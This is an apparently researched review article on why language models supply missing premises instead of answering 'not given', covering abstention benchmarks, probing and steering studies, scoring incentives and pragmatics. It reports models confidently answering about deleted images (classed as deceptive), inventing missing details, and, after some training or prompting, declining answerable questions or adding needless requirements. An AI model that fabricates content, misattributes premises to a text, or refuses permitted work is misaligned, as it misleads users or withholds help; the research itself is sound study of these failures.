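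Gu and colleagues then trained the models to write down whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't. After this training, both models abstained more than 99% of the time when they had detected a gap. Overall abstention rose to 88.5% for the DeepSeek model and 72.4% for the Qwen model, which still missed the gap in more than a quarter of the questions. Both models had originally attempted every answerable question, but after the training the DeepSeek model declined 7.6% of them and the Qwen model declined 5.3%.

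A similar pattern appears in questions about cause and effect. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang et al., 2026) describes golfers who score better with one brand of ball but who also have more experience and train harder. Concluding that the ball improves their scores requires the missing premise that equally skilled players would also do better with it. On 1,000 cases with similar flaws, five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, named the flaw 77% to 91% of the time. Yet in about half of all cases, they named it and then gave a final answer that ignored it.

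*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models often identify a missing premise early but don't commit to that judgement, and instead keep rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. So a model that remarks that the price is missing may be considering this as one of several possibilities, rather than reaching a firm conclusion and then disregarding it.

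Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, saw both behaviours in five reasoning models. Their prompt forbade additional assumptions and told the models to reply "I don't know" if information was missing, so accepting a premise from the user cannot explain the answers. The models still abstained on only 16.9% to 54.2% of the flawed mathematics problems in a test set.

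Many of the failures, however, ended without a definite answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B made up the missing details on 27.8% of the problems, but on another 55.3% it was still reasoning when it reached the length limit. In one problem, it had to evaluate an expression containing ⊗, an operation the problem did not define. Its reasoning suggested that information might be missing, then that the operation might have some standard property, and kept repeating itself without reaching a conclusion. When the researchers interrupted runs like this one and asked for an answer, more than half produced a correct abstention at some point.

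### Reading a model's internal states

A model may also detect a gap without mentioning it. As a model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called its internal state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text from those numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If h is the internal state and w is the list of weights, the probe predicts a gap when the sum w · h is above a chosen threshold.

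Liu and colleagues trained probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable mathematics problems. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes classified new problems with more than 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy increased as the reasoning went on, but some of that increase may have come from the probes picking up doubts the models had written down, rather than an unstated judgement.

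Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, looked for a signal that a statement is neither true nor false given what the model has learned. They trained probes on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For the "neither" statements they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They found a "neither" signal distinct from the signals for true and false in 16 open models. Probes with only the labels "true" and "false" often labeled these statements true or false with confidence.

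The models' replies did not reliably reflect this signal. When asked to classify the statements, the models tended to overuse one label, which was "false" for Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct.

The "neither" signal is only loosely related to a "not given" judgement, because it concerns what the model has learned rather than what a text supports. The probe may also be detecting unfamiliar words, since all the "neither" statements used invented names. The probe might well miss the gap in a passage that mentions Marie Curie's studies but not her Nobel Prize, because the name and the prize are both familiar.

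More generally, probes show that information is present in a model's internal state, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, notes that the information a probe finds may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on later steps.

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it from the model's internal representations and checking whether its behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), earlier work with this method found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily show how much the information matters for the task. A probe that detects 90% of gaps could therefore be reading a signal that has no effect on the model's answer.

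### Interventions that changed the answers

The intervention closest to the "not given" task comes from Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT passages with questions that the passage either did or didn't answer. As in the study of validity by Bertolazzi and colleagues, they took the difference between two average internal states as a direction:

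v = average h (unanswerable) − average h (answerable)

They calculated v at many points in each model, added each version to the model's internal state, and kept the one that most increased the chance of the reply "unanswerable".

Used as a probe, this direction identified 83.6% of unanswerable questions in Llama and 81.9% in Gemma. Both models abstained less often than that, even when the prompt encouraged them to abstain. Adding a large multiple of the direction made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions. Subtracting it lowered abstention to 19.4%, so the models answered most of these questions.

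So this signal does affect the answer. But adding it also made the models abstain on 95.2% of answerable questions. Lavi and colleagues had selected the direction partly for how strongly it made models output the word "unanswerable", so it may carry a general tendency to abstain as well as information about the passage. Strengthening it doesn't help a model distinguish questions that have a gap from those that don't.

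Liu and colleagues avoided most of this drawback by intervening only when their probe indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable. They then inserted a warning into the model's reasoning that information might be missing, with an instruction to stop rather than guess, and had the model finish early. Abstention rose from 16.9% to 60.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 54.2% to 78.2% for Qwen3-14B. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by no more than about 2.5 points for any model on the same test set.

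The warning was essential, because when the researchers made the DeepSeek model finish early without it, made-up answers rose from 27.8% to 33.4%. Their method left the internal signal unchanged, so it shows that an outside monitor can use the signal well, but not that the model normally does.

Strengthening a signal may also do little for errors that a model makes confidently. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, asked three models factual questions and pushed their internal states towards "unknown". Among wrong answers that a model seldom repeated when asked again, the push turned 18% to 44% into abstentions. Among wrong answers that it gave at least four times out of five, the push turned only 2% to 5% into abstentions. A push in a random direction, with the same side effects on unrelated text, converted at most 9% of the seldom-repeated errors,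 so the direction mattered.

The questions tested recall and came without a passage. If the same holds for reading tasks, a model that assumes the same missing premise every time will be much harder to correct this way than one whose answers vary.

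## Third explanation: training rewards a definite answer

According to the incentive explanation, models guess because the people who train and test them give credit for right answers and none for saying that the answer isn't given. If a model has learned this from training, noticing a gap will make little difference to its answer.

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers use post-training to teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. Some stages of post-training use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many responses, a rule scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers then compare finished models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. If the scoring favours guesses, a model that guesses will do better in training and on the benchmarks.

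### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument with a calculation. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while abstaining earns none. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining.

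The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about one chance in 365 of being right, so on a test, guessing would still be more likely to earn a point than leaving the answer blank.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines how ten popular benchmarks score "I don't know". Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give "I don't know" no credit. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses from 1 to 10, and its grading guide may put "I don't know" below a fair response that contains made-up facts.

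Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Abstaining still earns 0. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t.

For a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but that penalty corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) If a model is 80% sure of an answer, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. Under ordinary scoring, the same guess would have an expected score of 0.6.

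The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the older model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, so it must have left about half unanswered. Under ordinary scoring, o4-mini scores slightly higher. With a one-point penalty for errors (t = 0.5), o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

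Some exams for people deduct points for wrong answers, as India's JEE does and earlier versions of the American SAT did. Researchers have also built separate hallucination tests with penalties. Kalai and colleagues argue that these tests won't change much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing, so they want penalties in those benchmarks. They also want the threshold stated openly, because otherwise developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and no single level of caution is best for every test.

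The argument needs some adjustment for "not given" items, because a reading test that lists "cannot say" as an option gives full credit when that answer is correct, so guessing has no built-in advantage. The incentive has to come from training, where nearly every question may have an answer. Training on such questions gives a model no reason to learn that information can be missing. If the price of Tessa's notebooks isn't given, the model's best strategy is to assume one, since it might match the price used in the expected answer. The model may then continue to fill in missing information on tests where "not given" would earn credit. On this view, more training on questions with definite answers should make models worse at abstaining.

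### AbstentionBench and the models of early 2025

Kirichenko and colleagues ran the broadest test of this prediction. Their benchmark, AbstentionBench, contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. The questions come from 20 datasets, 16 of them chosen from 82 candidates and four added on maths and science.

They made three of the maths and science datasets from existing benchmarks (GSM8K, GPQA and parts of MMLU). They selected problems that give some context before the final question, then made a second copy of each with all the context deleted. If a problem says that Tessa bought four notebooks at £2 each and paid with a £20 note, the second copy contains only "How much change did she get?" This removes far more than a single premise, so the gap should be easier to notice than most. The fourth dataset consists of maths word problems that other researchers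 had altered to make them unanswerable.

The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, which is 100% minus the false-commitment rate. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response abstained, using a generous definition that included expressing uncertainty or answering only part of a question. It was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled, so small differences between models don't mean much.

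The models dated from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B abstained most often on average, but results varied greatly between datasets. Some models were nearly perfect on a set of questions whose answers nobody knows, but models almost never abstained on MediQ, a medical dataset. Size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 abstained about as often with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

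More accurate models abstained more on the GSM8K problems without context, but less on questions about facts that had changed since the models' training.

### Effects of each stage of training

Kirichenko and colleagues could separate the stages of post-training because the developers of the Tülu 3 family of models had released versions from the end of each stage. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In the second, it learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. In the last, reinforcement learning, it gets points for correct answers that a program can check, such as the result of a calculation.

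Abstention generally improved during the first two stages. The main exception was that supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced abstention on questions with missing context, the category closest to "not given". Reinforcement learning then reduced abstention overall.

The incentive explanation predicts the fall during reinforcement learning. It doesn't explain the sharp drop during supervised fine-tuning as easily, because that stage doesn't reward right answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training examples included few questions with missing context. If so, the model may have learned to answer because nearly every example included an answer, and rewards would be only one way of teaching the habit.

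In the same study, two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were made from. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, made from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1, made from Qwen2.5-32B. Abstention fell even on maths and science questions, which reasoning training concentrates on and which s1.1 answered more accurately than Qwen2.5-32B did.

This comparison is weaker evidence about rewards than it may seem, because both reasoning models learned by imitating reasoning that another model had written and were not themselves rewarded for correct answers. They could have picked up the habit from a model that was, but the experiment can't show whether they did.

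Giving a model more time to reason didn't help either. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then made it answer. With higher limits, its accuracy rose, but it abstained about as often on the GSM8K problems and less often on the altered word problems. The DeepSeek model showed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. One possible reason is that a longer attempt gives the model more chances to invent the missing details, which it often did.

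Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when given a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's question) describing when they shouldn't answer. The share of abstentions that were justified did not fall significantly. The post-trained models were therefore able to abstain more often than they did by default. Kirichenko and colleagues doubted that such a prompt would correct the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

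### What later models do

In 2025, OpenAI changed its training to reward GPT-5 for admitting when a task was partly or entirely impossible. In some of the tasks it gave the model, web browsing and other tools had stopped working. In others, OpenAI had removed important content from the user's request.

In one test, OpenAI deleted all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that the earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The table compares the two models on this and other tests, with GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. The first three rows show how often OpenAI classified a response as deceptive, which includes answering a question about a missing image.

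| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Charts with the image deleted | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing tools that don't work | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench (failure to abstain) | 56% | 47% |

These results support the incentive explanation, because the behaviour changed in the way the new training rewarded. They aren't conclusive, since GPT-5 differed from o3 in other ways too. The improvement was also much larger on tests that resembled the new training tasks than on AbstentionBench, where GPT-5 still answered nearly half of the unanswerable questions. Training a model to report that an image is missing does not seem to carry over fully to other kinds of missing information.

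The progress on deleted images also didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the next two versions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, on prompts with strict and lenient rules for answer format. With strict rules, such as outputting only an integer, the rate of answering rose from 34.3% for GPT-5.1 to 88.8% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 tended to prioritize the format instruction over abstaining. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose with lenient rules, from 34.1% to 54%.

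Over the same period, deceptive responses in real ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, so the test with deleted images is a poor guide to a model's overall honesty. Still, the strict prompts show that two things developers want from a model, honesty and following instructions, can conflict. A model that explains that the image is missing breaks the format instruction, which a bare integer would satisfy.

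Scores on health questions show a similar conflict. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 asked for missing context much less often than GPT-5.2. This helped when the user had supplied enough information, but hurt when something might be missing. The model's score on the relevant set of criteria still rose from 94.5% to 96.6%, so a developer who looked only at that total could miss the new weakness.

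Anthropic's models got better at handling missing information in 2026. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial digest of the company's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model a score of 93.8% on prompts with missing context, up from 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model. On questions with false premises, the score rose only from 76% to 80%. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's because the tests are different, but they again suggest that models can improve more at handling one kind of gap than another.

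In September 2026, OpenAI described a more selective aim for GPT-6 Astra. The company says the model fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, the model is meant to continue with sensible assumptions where appropriate, but wait before consequential decisions. A model like this would need to learn which gaps matter, so rewarding it for abstaining whenever anything is missing would be a mistake. Newer models can also be too cautious, as Astra was on the Arctic science questions.

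### Training models to express doubt

If the scoring rule causes the problem, a better rule should reduce it. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, tried two such rules on factual questions.

Under the first rule, the model gives an answer and states its confidence c as a number between 0 and 1. It receives 2c − c² points if the answer is right and −c² points if it is wrong. If the real chance of being right is p, the average reward is

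p(2c − c²) − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c²

The expected score is highest when c = p, so it rewards accurate confidence. For example, a model with a 30% chance of being right can expect −0.27 points if it states 90% confidence, but 0.09 if it states 30%.

Before training, the model stated a confidence above 0.7 for 88.6% of its wrong answers. After training, it did so for 3.9%. The average difference between stated confidence and accuracy fell from about 38 percentage points to 5. Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 34.5% to 35.8%.

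The second rule trained a model to write a marker of uncertainty while it was still reasoning. A correct answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it. Under these rewards, using the marker gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below about 57%.

After this training, the share of wrong answers that came with the marker rose from 38% to 58.7%, so about two fifths still had no warning. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but this probably overstates the improvement in the model's knowledge, because Guo and colleagues graded the final answer line. The original model completed that line in only 58.9% of its responses, while the trained model almost always completed it.

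Neither method teaches a model to withhold an answer, and the questions tested factual knowledge rather than whether a passage supports a statement. The training by Gu and colleagues is a closer remedy for "not given" items. It made the models abstain much more often, but they also declined some answerable questions.

Abstaining on uncertain questions inevitably loses some correct answers. Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to each of 100 answers, and that confidence is accurate. At a threshold of 75%, it should abstain on all of them, which avoids 30 wrong answers but loses 70 right ones. That may be sensible for drug doses but not for pub quizzes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm from an error, and that this harm varies too much between uses for a general test to capture.

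### Which gaps models fill

Rewards can explain why models keep guessing, but the guessing begins before models are trained with rewards. McKenna and colleagues found attestation bias even in models trained only to predict text.

Kalai and colleagues offer a separate, statistical explanation for errors at this stage. They compare writing true statements with the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones in an even mix of the two. They prove that, under certain conditions, the rate at which a model writes false statements is at least about twice its error rate on the simpler task. For example, if people's birthdays follow no pattern, a model can only guess the ones it hasn't seen. It will then misjudge about half of the statements about those birthdays, and nearly all the birthdays it gives for those people will be wrong.

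The main conditions are that there are many more false statements than true ones and that the model's probabilities match how often things occur in its training text. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would be a poor imitation of that text. Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it should, and the scoring argument is one explanation for why it often doesn't.

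The scoring argument alone can't predict which gaps a model will fill. If wrong answers aren't penalized, any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. Yet the models that Madiraju tested answered much more often when a planted premise supplied a price than when it supplied a place of birth. The argument also can't explain why models abstained on nearly all of one AbstentionBench dataset and almost none of another.

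A supporter of the incentive explanation could reply that some guesses are more likely to score than others. Guessing a missing price allows a calculation that may produce the marker's answer, while guessing a missing birthplace doesn't. A guess is also unlikely to score on a question that nobody can answer, because the marker probably has no answer for it to match. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on what the model has learned about which kinds of question usually have answers. To predict what the model will do with a particular gap, we need to know that as well as the scoring rule.

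Penalties based on confidence are also limited for "not given" judgments in particular, because they discourage only low-confidence guesses and many missing premises are almost certain. For example, a model can assign a 99% probability to rye containing gluten, and therefore to the bakery's dark loaf containing it, even though the text doesn't mention gluten. If the model uses that probability as its confidence that "true" is the correct answer, it will answer "true" at any of the thresholds discussed above. To learn the difference, it needs training questions where the statement is plainly true but the correct answer is "not given".

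## The opposing view: filling gaps is the right reading of most requests

Suppose a customer who can't eat gluten copies the bakery's description of its dark rye loaf into a chatbot and asks whether the loaf is safe. The right answer is no, because rye contains gluten. The verdict based strictly on the description is still "not given", but that reply could be dangerous.

The three explanations above treat gap-filling as a fault. A defender of the models can object that supplying missing premises is part of understanding language, and is an error only under a special rule, such as the one in a reading exam. Most requests have no such rule. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg doesn't mention the egg's size or the altitude, but still expects a number of minutes.

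### How conversation supplies premises

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of this in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). He argued that speakers normally follow a cooperative principle, contributing what the purpose of the conversation requires. They try to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give enough information but not too much. Hearers rely on this to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

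In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The driver can conclude that, as far as the passer-by knows, the garage is open and has petrol to sell, since the reply would otherwise be pointless. Grice called this kind of conclusion an implicature. The reply doesn't entail that the garage is open, because the passer-by could add "but it's closed today" without contradiction. On a reading test, "The garage is open" would therefore be "not given", but a driver who didn't infer it would miss the point of the reply.

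David Lewis, another philosopher, described a related process in "Scorekeeping in a Language Game" (1979). Speakers often take for granted something their listeners don't yet know. If someone says "My brother's train is late", listeners normally accept that she has a brother, although she never asserted it. Lewis called this accommodation. Within certain limits, when a remark presupposes something new, listeners start taking it for granted too.

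Accommodation makes some answers based on planted premises look more reasonable. A model that calculates a total "given that" Jones sells each item for $3 accepts the price, as a cooperative listener would.

Rejecting a presupposition also takes effort. Gubelmann and colleagues discuss a similar case, the sentence "Bern, the capital of Switzerland, is the largest city of the country." Someone who replies "This is not true" denies only that Bern is the largest city. Switzerland has no official capital, but a listener who wants to point that out has to do so separately.

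### What should inference tests measure?

Researchers who design inference tests have argued about this issue since 2005, when the first Recognizing Textual Entailment challenge, a competition for computer systems, was held. The organisers wanted systems to draw the conclusions a typical reader would. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) objected that this mixed different kinds of inference, and wanted tests to separate what a text's language commits its writer to from what readers add from their knowledge of the world. Manning (2006) sided with the organisers in *Robust Textual Inference*, describing the task as drawing conclusions as a human would, using whatever common sense that requires.

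*Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) gives several reasons for preferring ordinary inference. One is that strict entailment excludes conclusions nearly everyone would draw. "There are Algerians in Paris" doesn't strictly entail "There are Algerians in France", because Paris could become part of another country. "Most of the passengers survived" doesn't strictly entail that some died either, but a reader would expect the writer to say "all" if everyone had survived.

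Strict entailment also admits conclusions that no reader would draw. A text that contradicts itself can never be true, so it entails every statement, however unrelated. A set of simple axioms entails all of its theorems, including those nobody has proved yet.

But the typical reader is an imperfect standard too. Anyone who reads "Lions are dangerous" could infer that they are reading something, but that inference doesn't depend on what the sentence says. Korman and colleagues therefore propose that a text entails a statement if a typical reader would be justified in inferring what the statement says from what the text says. The word "justified" matters for gap-filling because, without it, a common mistake would count as correct. The research on belief bias shows that people often accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

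A typical reader's inferences can also depend on the setting. Taking "most" to mean "not all" is an example of a scalar implicature. According to *Non-monotonic reasoning in interpretation*, more than two thirds of participants preferred a reading without a scalar implicature when experimenters removed contextual cues. A reader may therefore infer that passengers died when the sentence is in a news report, but not when it stands alone in a test.

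### When readers disagree

A test based on ordinary inference works only if people agree on what follows from a text, but Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) found in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* that people often disagree. The disagreements persisted when the researchers collected more ratings and when they varied how much context the raters saw, so carelessness can't explain them all.

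If 60 of 100 careful readers label a pair "neutral" and 40 label it "entailment", a test that keeps only the majority label will count a model's answer of "entailment" as a false commitment, even though 40 readers chose it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski want models to predict the whole spread of human judgments instead. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), whose work Gubelmann and colleagues discuss, suggest adding a fourth label, "complicated".

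This is a serious problem for the idea that every item has one correct label under the ordinary standard. It is less of a problem for the strict standard, under which the correct answer doesn't depend on how many people choose it. On the mentor item, anyone can describe one company where the statement is true and another where it is false, so "cannot say" would be correct even if most readers chose "true". The strict standard still depends on readers agreeing about what the words mean, but this is usually easier than agreeing about what is probable.

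### The car wash problem

If filling gaps is part of understanding a request, we would expect models to make mistakes when they fail to fill them, too. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four leading models that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away. He asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car behind. The company Opper AI then tried the question on 53 models. When asked once, 42 recommended walking. Only five gave the right answer ten times out of ten.

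The question doesn't state that the car has to be at the car wash, or that it isn't there already, so on a strict reading nothing follows about whether to walk or drive. The right answer depends on these premises, which any driver would supply. The models seem to have supplied a different one, that short trips are best made on foot.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in *The Model Says Walk*. They gave six open models several rewordings of the question, and every answer was wrong. Changing the distance affected the models' preference between walking and driving 8.7 to 38 times as much as changing the goal did. As the distance grew, their preference shifted from walking to driving in much the same way whether the destination was a car wash or a coffee shop.

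Li and colleagues then wrote a benchmark of 500 questions, most of them with a tempting answer and an unstated requirement that rules it out. In one, a user asks for the quickest way to get a 500-pound gun safe upstairs and suggests carrying it alone. Fourteen models answered each question ten times, and under strict scoring they got credit only if all ten answers were right. Strict scores ranged from 49.6% for Qwen3-32B to 74.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On single attempts, the models were right 70.3% to 86.0% of the time, so many of them could answer correctly but didn't do so reliably. A small hint, such as emphasising "my car", raised the average strict score from 59.2% to 74.5%.

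Each basic question had a matching version without the requirement. For example, the user might want to collect a gift card from the car wash, so walking makes sense. Twelve of the 14 models did worse on these versions, and the average strict score fell from 69.2% to 50.9%. Some of the right answers to the original questions must therefore have come from a general preference for the more cautious option.

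A follow-up study, *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), examined this preference with 100 scenarios. Each had an original version with a hidden requirement, one with the requirement removed and one with it stated. A fourth version added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, to check that any improvement came from stating the requirement rather than from the extra text. The table shows average accuracy over all attempts for five of the 14 models.

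| Model | Hidden requirement | Requirement removed | Requirement stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 | 79.2% | 50.5% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.6% | 60.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.2% | 79.2% | 93.8% |
| Grok 4.2 | 88.3% | 83.5% | 95.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.6% | 87.2% | 85.7% |

Seven models, including Llama-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, tended to act on the requirement even when it was absent. Two others, both from the GPT-OSS family, tended to miss it when it was present. The remaining five models were fairly balanced.

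The researchers also probed the internal states of two of the models. The probes distinguished the original questions from those without the requirement with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B, although they may have relied partly on differences in wording. The researchers then copied the internal state from the version that stated the requirement into the original version. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by almost 600 on average. In GPT-OSS-20B it had almost no effect, which is further evidence that a model can contain information about a missing premise without using it.

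Prompts that made models look for missing premises mostly made them more cautious. In the March study, telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for reaching the goal before answering raised its accuracy from 81.7% to 88.0%. In the follow-up, Li and colleagues tried four similar prompts on ten models. Accuracy on the original questions rose by only one to four percentage points on average, while accuracy on questions without the requirement fell by about 38 to 46 points. The prompts made models mention the requirement much more often, whether or not it applied.

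These figures may exaggerate the harm, because the cautious answer is sometimes only wasteful. One of the twin questions asks about moving a desk lamp upstairs, and the March paper acknowledges that either carrying it or hiring movers is acceptable. Still, cooperative reading includes recognising when a requirement doesn't apply, so a model that adds every requirement it can generate isn't reading cooperatively.

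### Applying logic too strictly

In the car wash problem, a model misses what the user's goal requires. *RULEBREAKERS* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2025) tested whether models also ignore common knowledge when an argument has a valid logical form. Suppose we are told that Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and that she is not in Sweden. It follows logically that she is in Stockholm. Most people who know that Stockholm is in Sweden would reject this conclusion and suspect a mistake in the premises.

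The researchers generated 12,800 arguments like this one and paired each with an ordinary version, for example by replacing Sweden with Germany. To get a pair right, a model had to reject the first conclusion and accept the second, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Llama-3-8B did best of the seven models, with 60.9% of pairs correct. Gemma-2-27B got only 7.1%. GPT-4o and Gemma accepted every conclusion in the ordinary versions, but they were among the worst at rejecting the conclusions in the original arguments.

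Chan and colleagues had removed the cities that any of the models failed to place in the right country, so lack of knowledge wasn't the problem. But all the models are from 2024, and the evidence about how people respond comes from earlier studies with a few dozen handwritten examples.

Whether the models were wrong depends on whether outside knowledge was allowed, which the prompts didn't specify. They asked only whether the conclusion followed from the premises or could be inferred from them. If only the text counts, Anne's being in Stockholm does follow, because the premises don't mention where Stockholm is. Researchers here expected factual knowledge to influence the verdict, which was counted as an error in the experiments on belief bias.

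### Reading between the lines

Models can also be stricter than people about everyday implications. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) notes that many models still default to literal readings when meaning depends on context. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues, 2026) asked two older models, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini, to extract everything they could infer from 30 short texts and then reject any unsupported inferences, and compared the results with the judgments of 280 people.

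On 15 texts about social situations, Mistral rejected about 22% of the statements that people also judged, while most people considered only 7% of them wrong. The models also chose "no clear relation" for a third of the questions about the order of events, compared with 6.7% for people. On 15 shorter, more factual texts, people rejected more of the inferences, and the overall difference in strictness was no longer statistically significant.

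De Santis and colleagues suggest that the factual texts gave people less support for speculation. But students judged the social texts and paid online workers judged the factual ones, so the difference may come partly from using two groups of people. The study is too small to show that models in general are stricter than people, but it is evidence against the idea that models fill every gap they can, at least when a prompt asks them to check their inferences.

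### Where the defence fails

The opposing view describes well how models should behave by default in conversation, but it does not justify filling gaps after a clear instruction to use only the text. Under Grice's cooperative principle, speakers should contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires. After such an instruction, the purpose is to judge what the text supports, so a model that adds an outside fact is being uncooperative.

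Accommodation doesn't justify attributing the new premise to the text either. If a model writes "the passage states" before using a number that only the user supplied, the attribution is false, and a user who trusts it may repeat it to others.

Lewis's account also doesn't cover some gaps, because it is about listeners accommodating what the speaker takes for granted. The owner who asks about prednisone may take it for granted that the question has an answer, but not that the dog weighs 8 kg. If the model assumes this weight and replies "40 mg", the assumption comes from the model alone, and the owner can't notice it unless the model mentions it. The same applies to the price of Tessa's notebooks.

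### Conditional answers

A model can often avoid this problem by making the missing premise a condition of the answer, as in the reply that Jones's total would be $42 if each item costs $3. This answer is acceptable even on a strict reading, because of a basic fact about entailment:

T and p together entail h exactly when T entails "if p, then h".

The text supports the claim that the total is $42 if the assumption holds, but not the total on its own. The user gets the calculation and can see what it depends on.

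When a missing number could take many values, a formula is better than a single example. The model could tell the dog's owner to multiply the dog's weight in kilograms by 5 mg. If it gave only the dose for an 8 kg dog, a hurried owner might remember the 40 mg and forget that it depends on the dog's weight.

Conditional answers have drawbacks, though. Users don't want to read "if Paris is in France" before an answer about Algerians, so a model still has to judge which premises the user would accept without comment. Some tasks allow only a single word or number. Conditional answers can also be hard to mark. In the March study of the car wash problem, the human markers and the automatic one disagreed in only a few cases, most of which involved hedged replies, such as one that allowed walking but added that driving would get the car there.

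Developers' published guidelines allow this middle course. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI wanted models to try to help even when a request was unclear, while stating their assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asked the model to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider standards the user hasn't stated. Under either policy, a model could reasonably assume an ordinary egg when asked about boiling times, but it should ask for the dog's weight or give the dose as a formula.

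## How people are taught to answer "not given", and how models compare with them

People, like language models, have to learn to answer from the text alone. Students and job applicants practise this for particular tests, and their results are a standard for judging models.

### The rule in three tests

IELTS is an English exam that many universities require from applicants whose first language isn't English. Its academic reading paper gives candidates 60 minutes to answer 40 questions on three texts. In one type of question, they decide whether a statement is "true", "false" or "not given" according to the text. A statement is "false" only if the text contradicts it, and candidates must not use anything they already know about the topic. A variant with the answers "yes", "no" and "not given" covers the writer's opinions instead of facts.

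Moore, Morton and Price, in *Construct validity in the IELTS Academic Reading test*, classified 494 reading items and found that 26% were of this type, more than any other type.

Employers use a similar format with the answers "true", "false" and "cannot say". The verbal ability test in the study by Hickman and colleagues, which includes the mentor example, allows 18 minutes for 24 such items, or 45 seconds each.

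Law firms and other employers use the Watson-Glaser test to assess critical thinking. Candidates answer its inference section on a graded scale of "true", "probably true", "insufficient data", "probably false" and "false". They may use common knowledge to judge what is probable.

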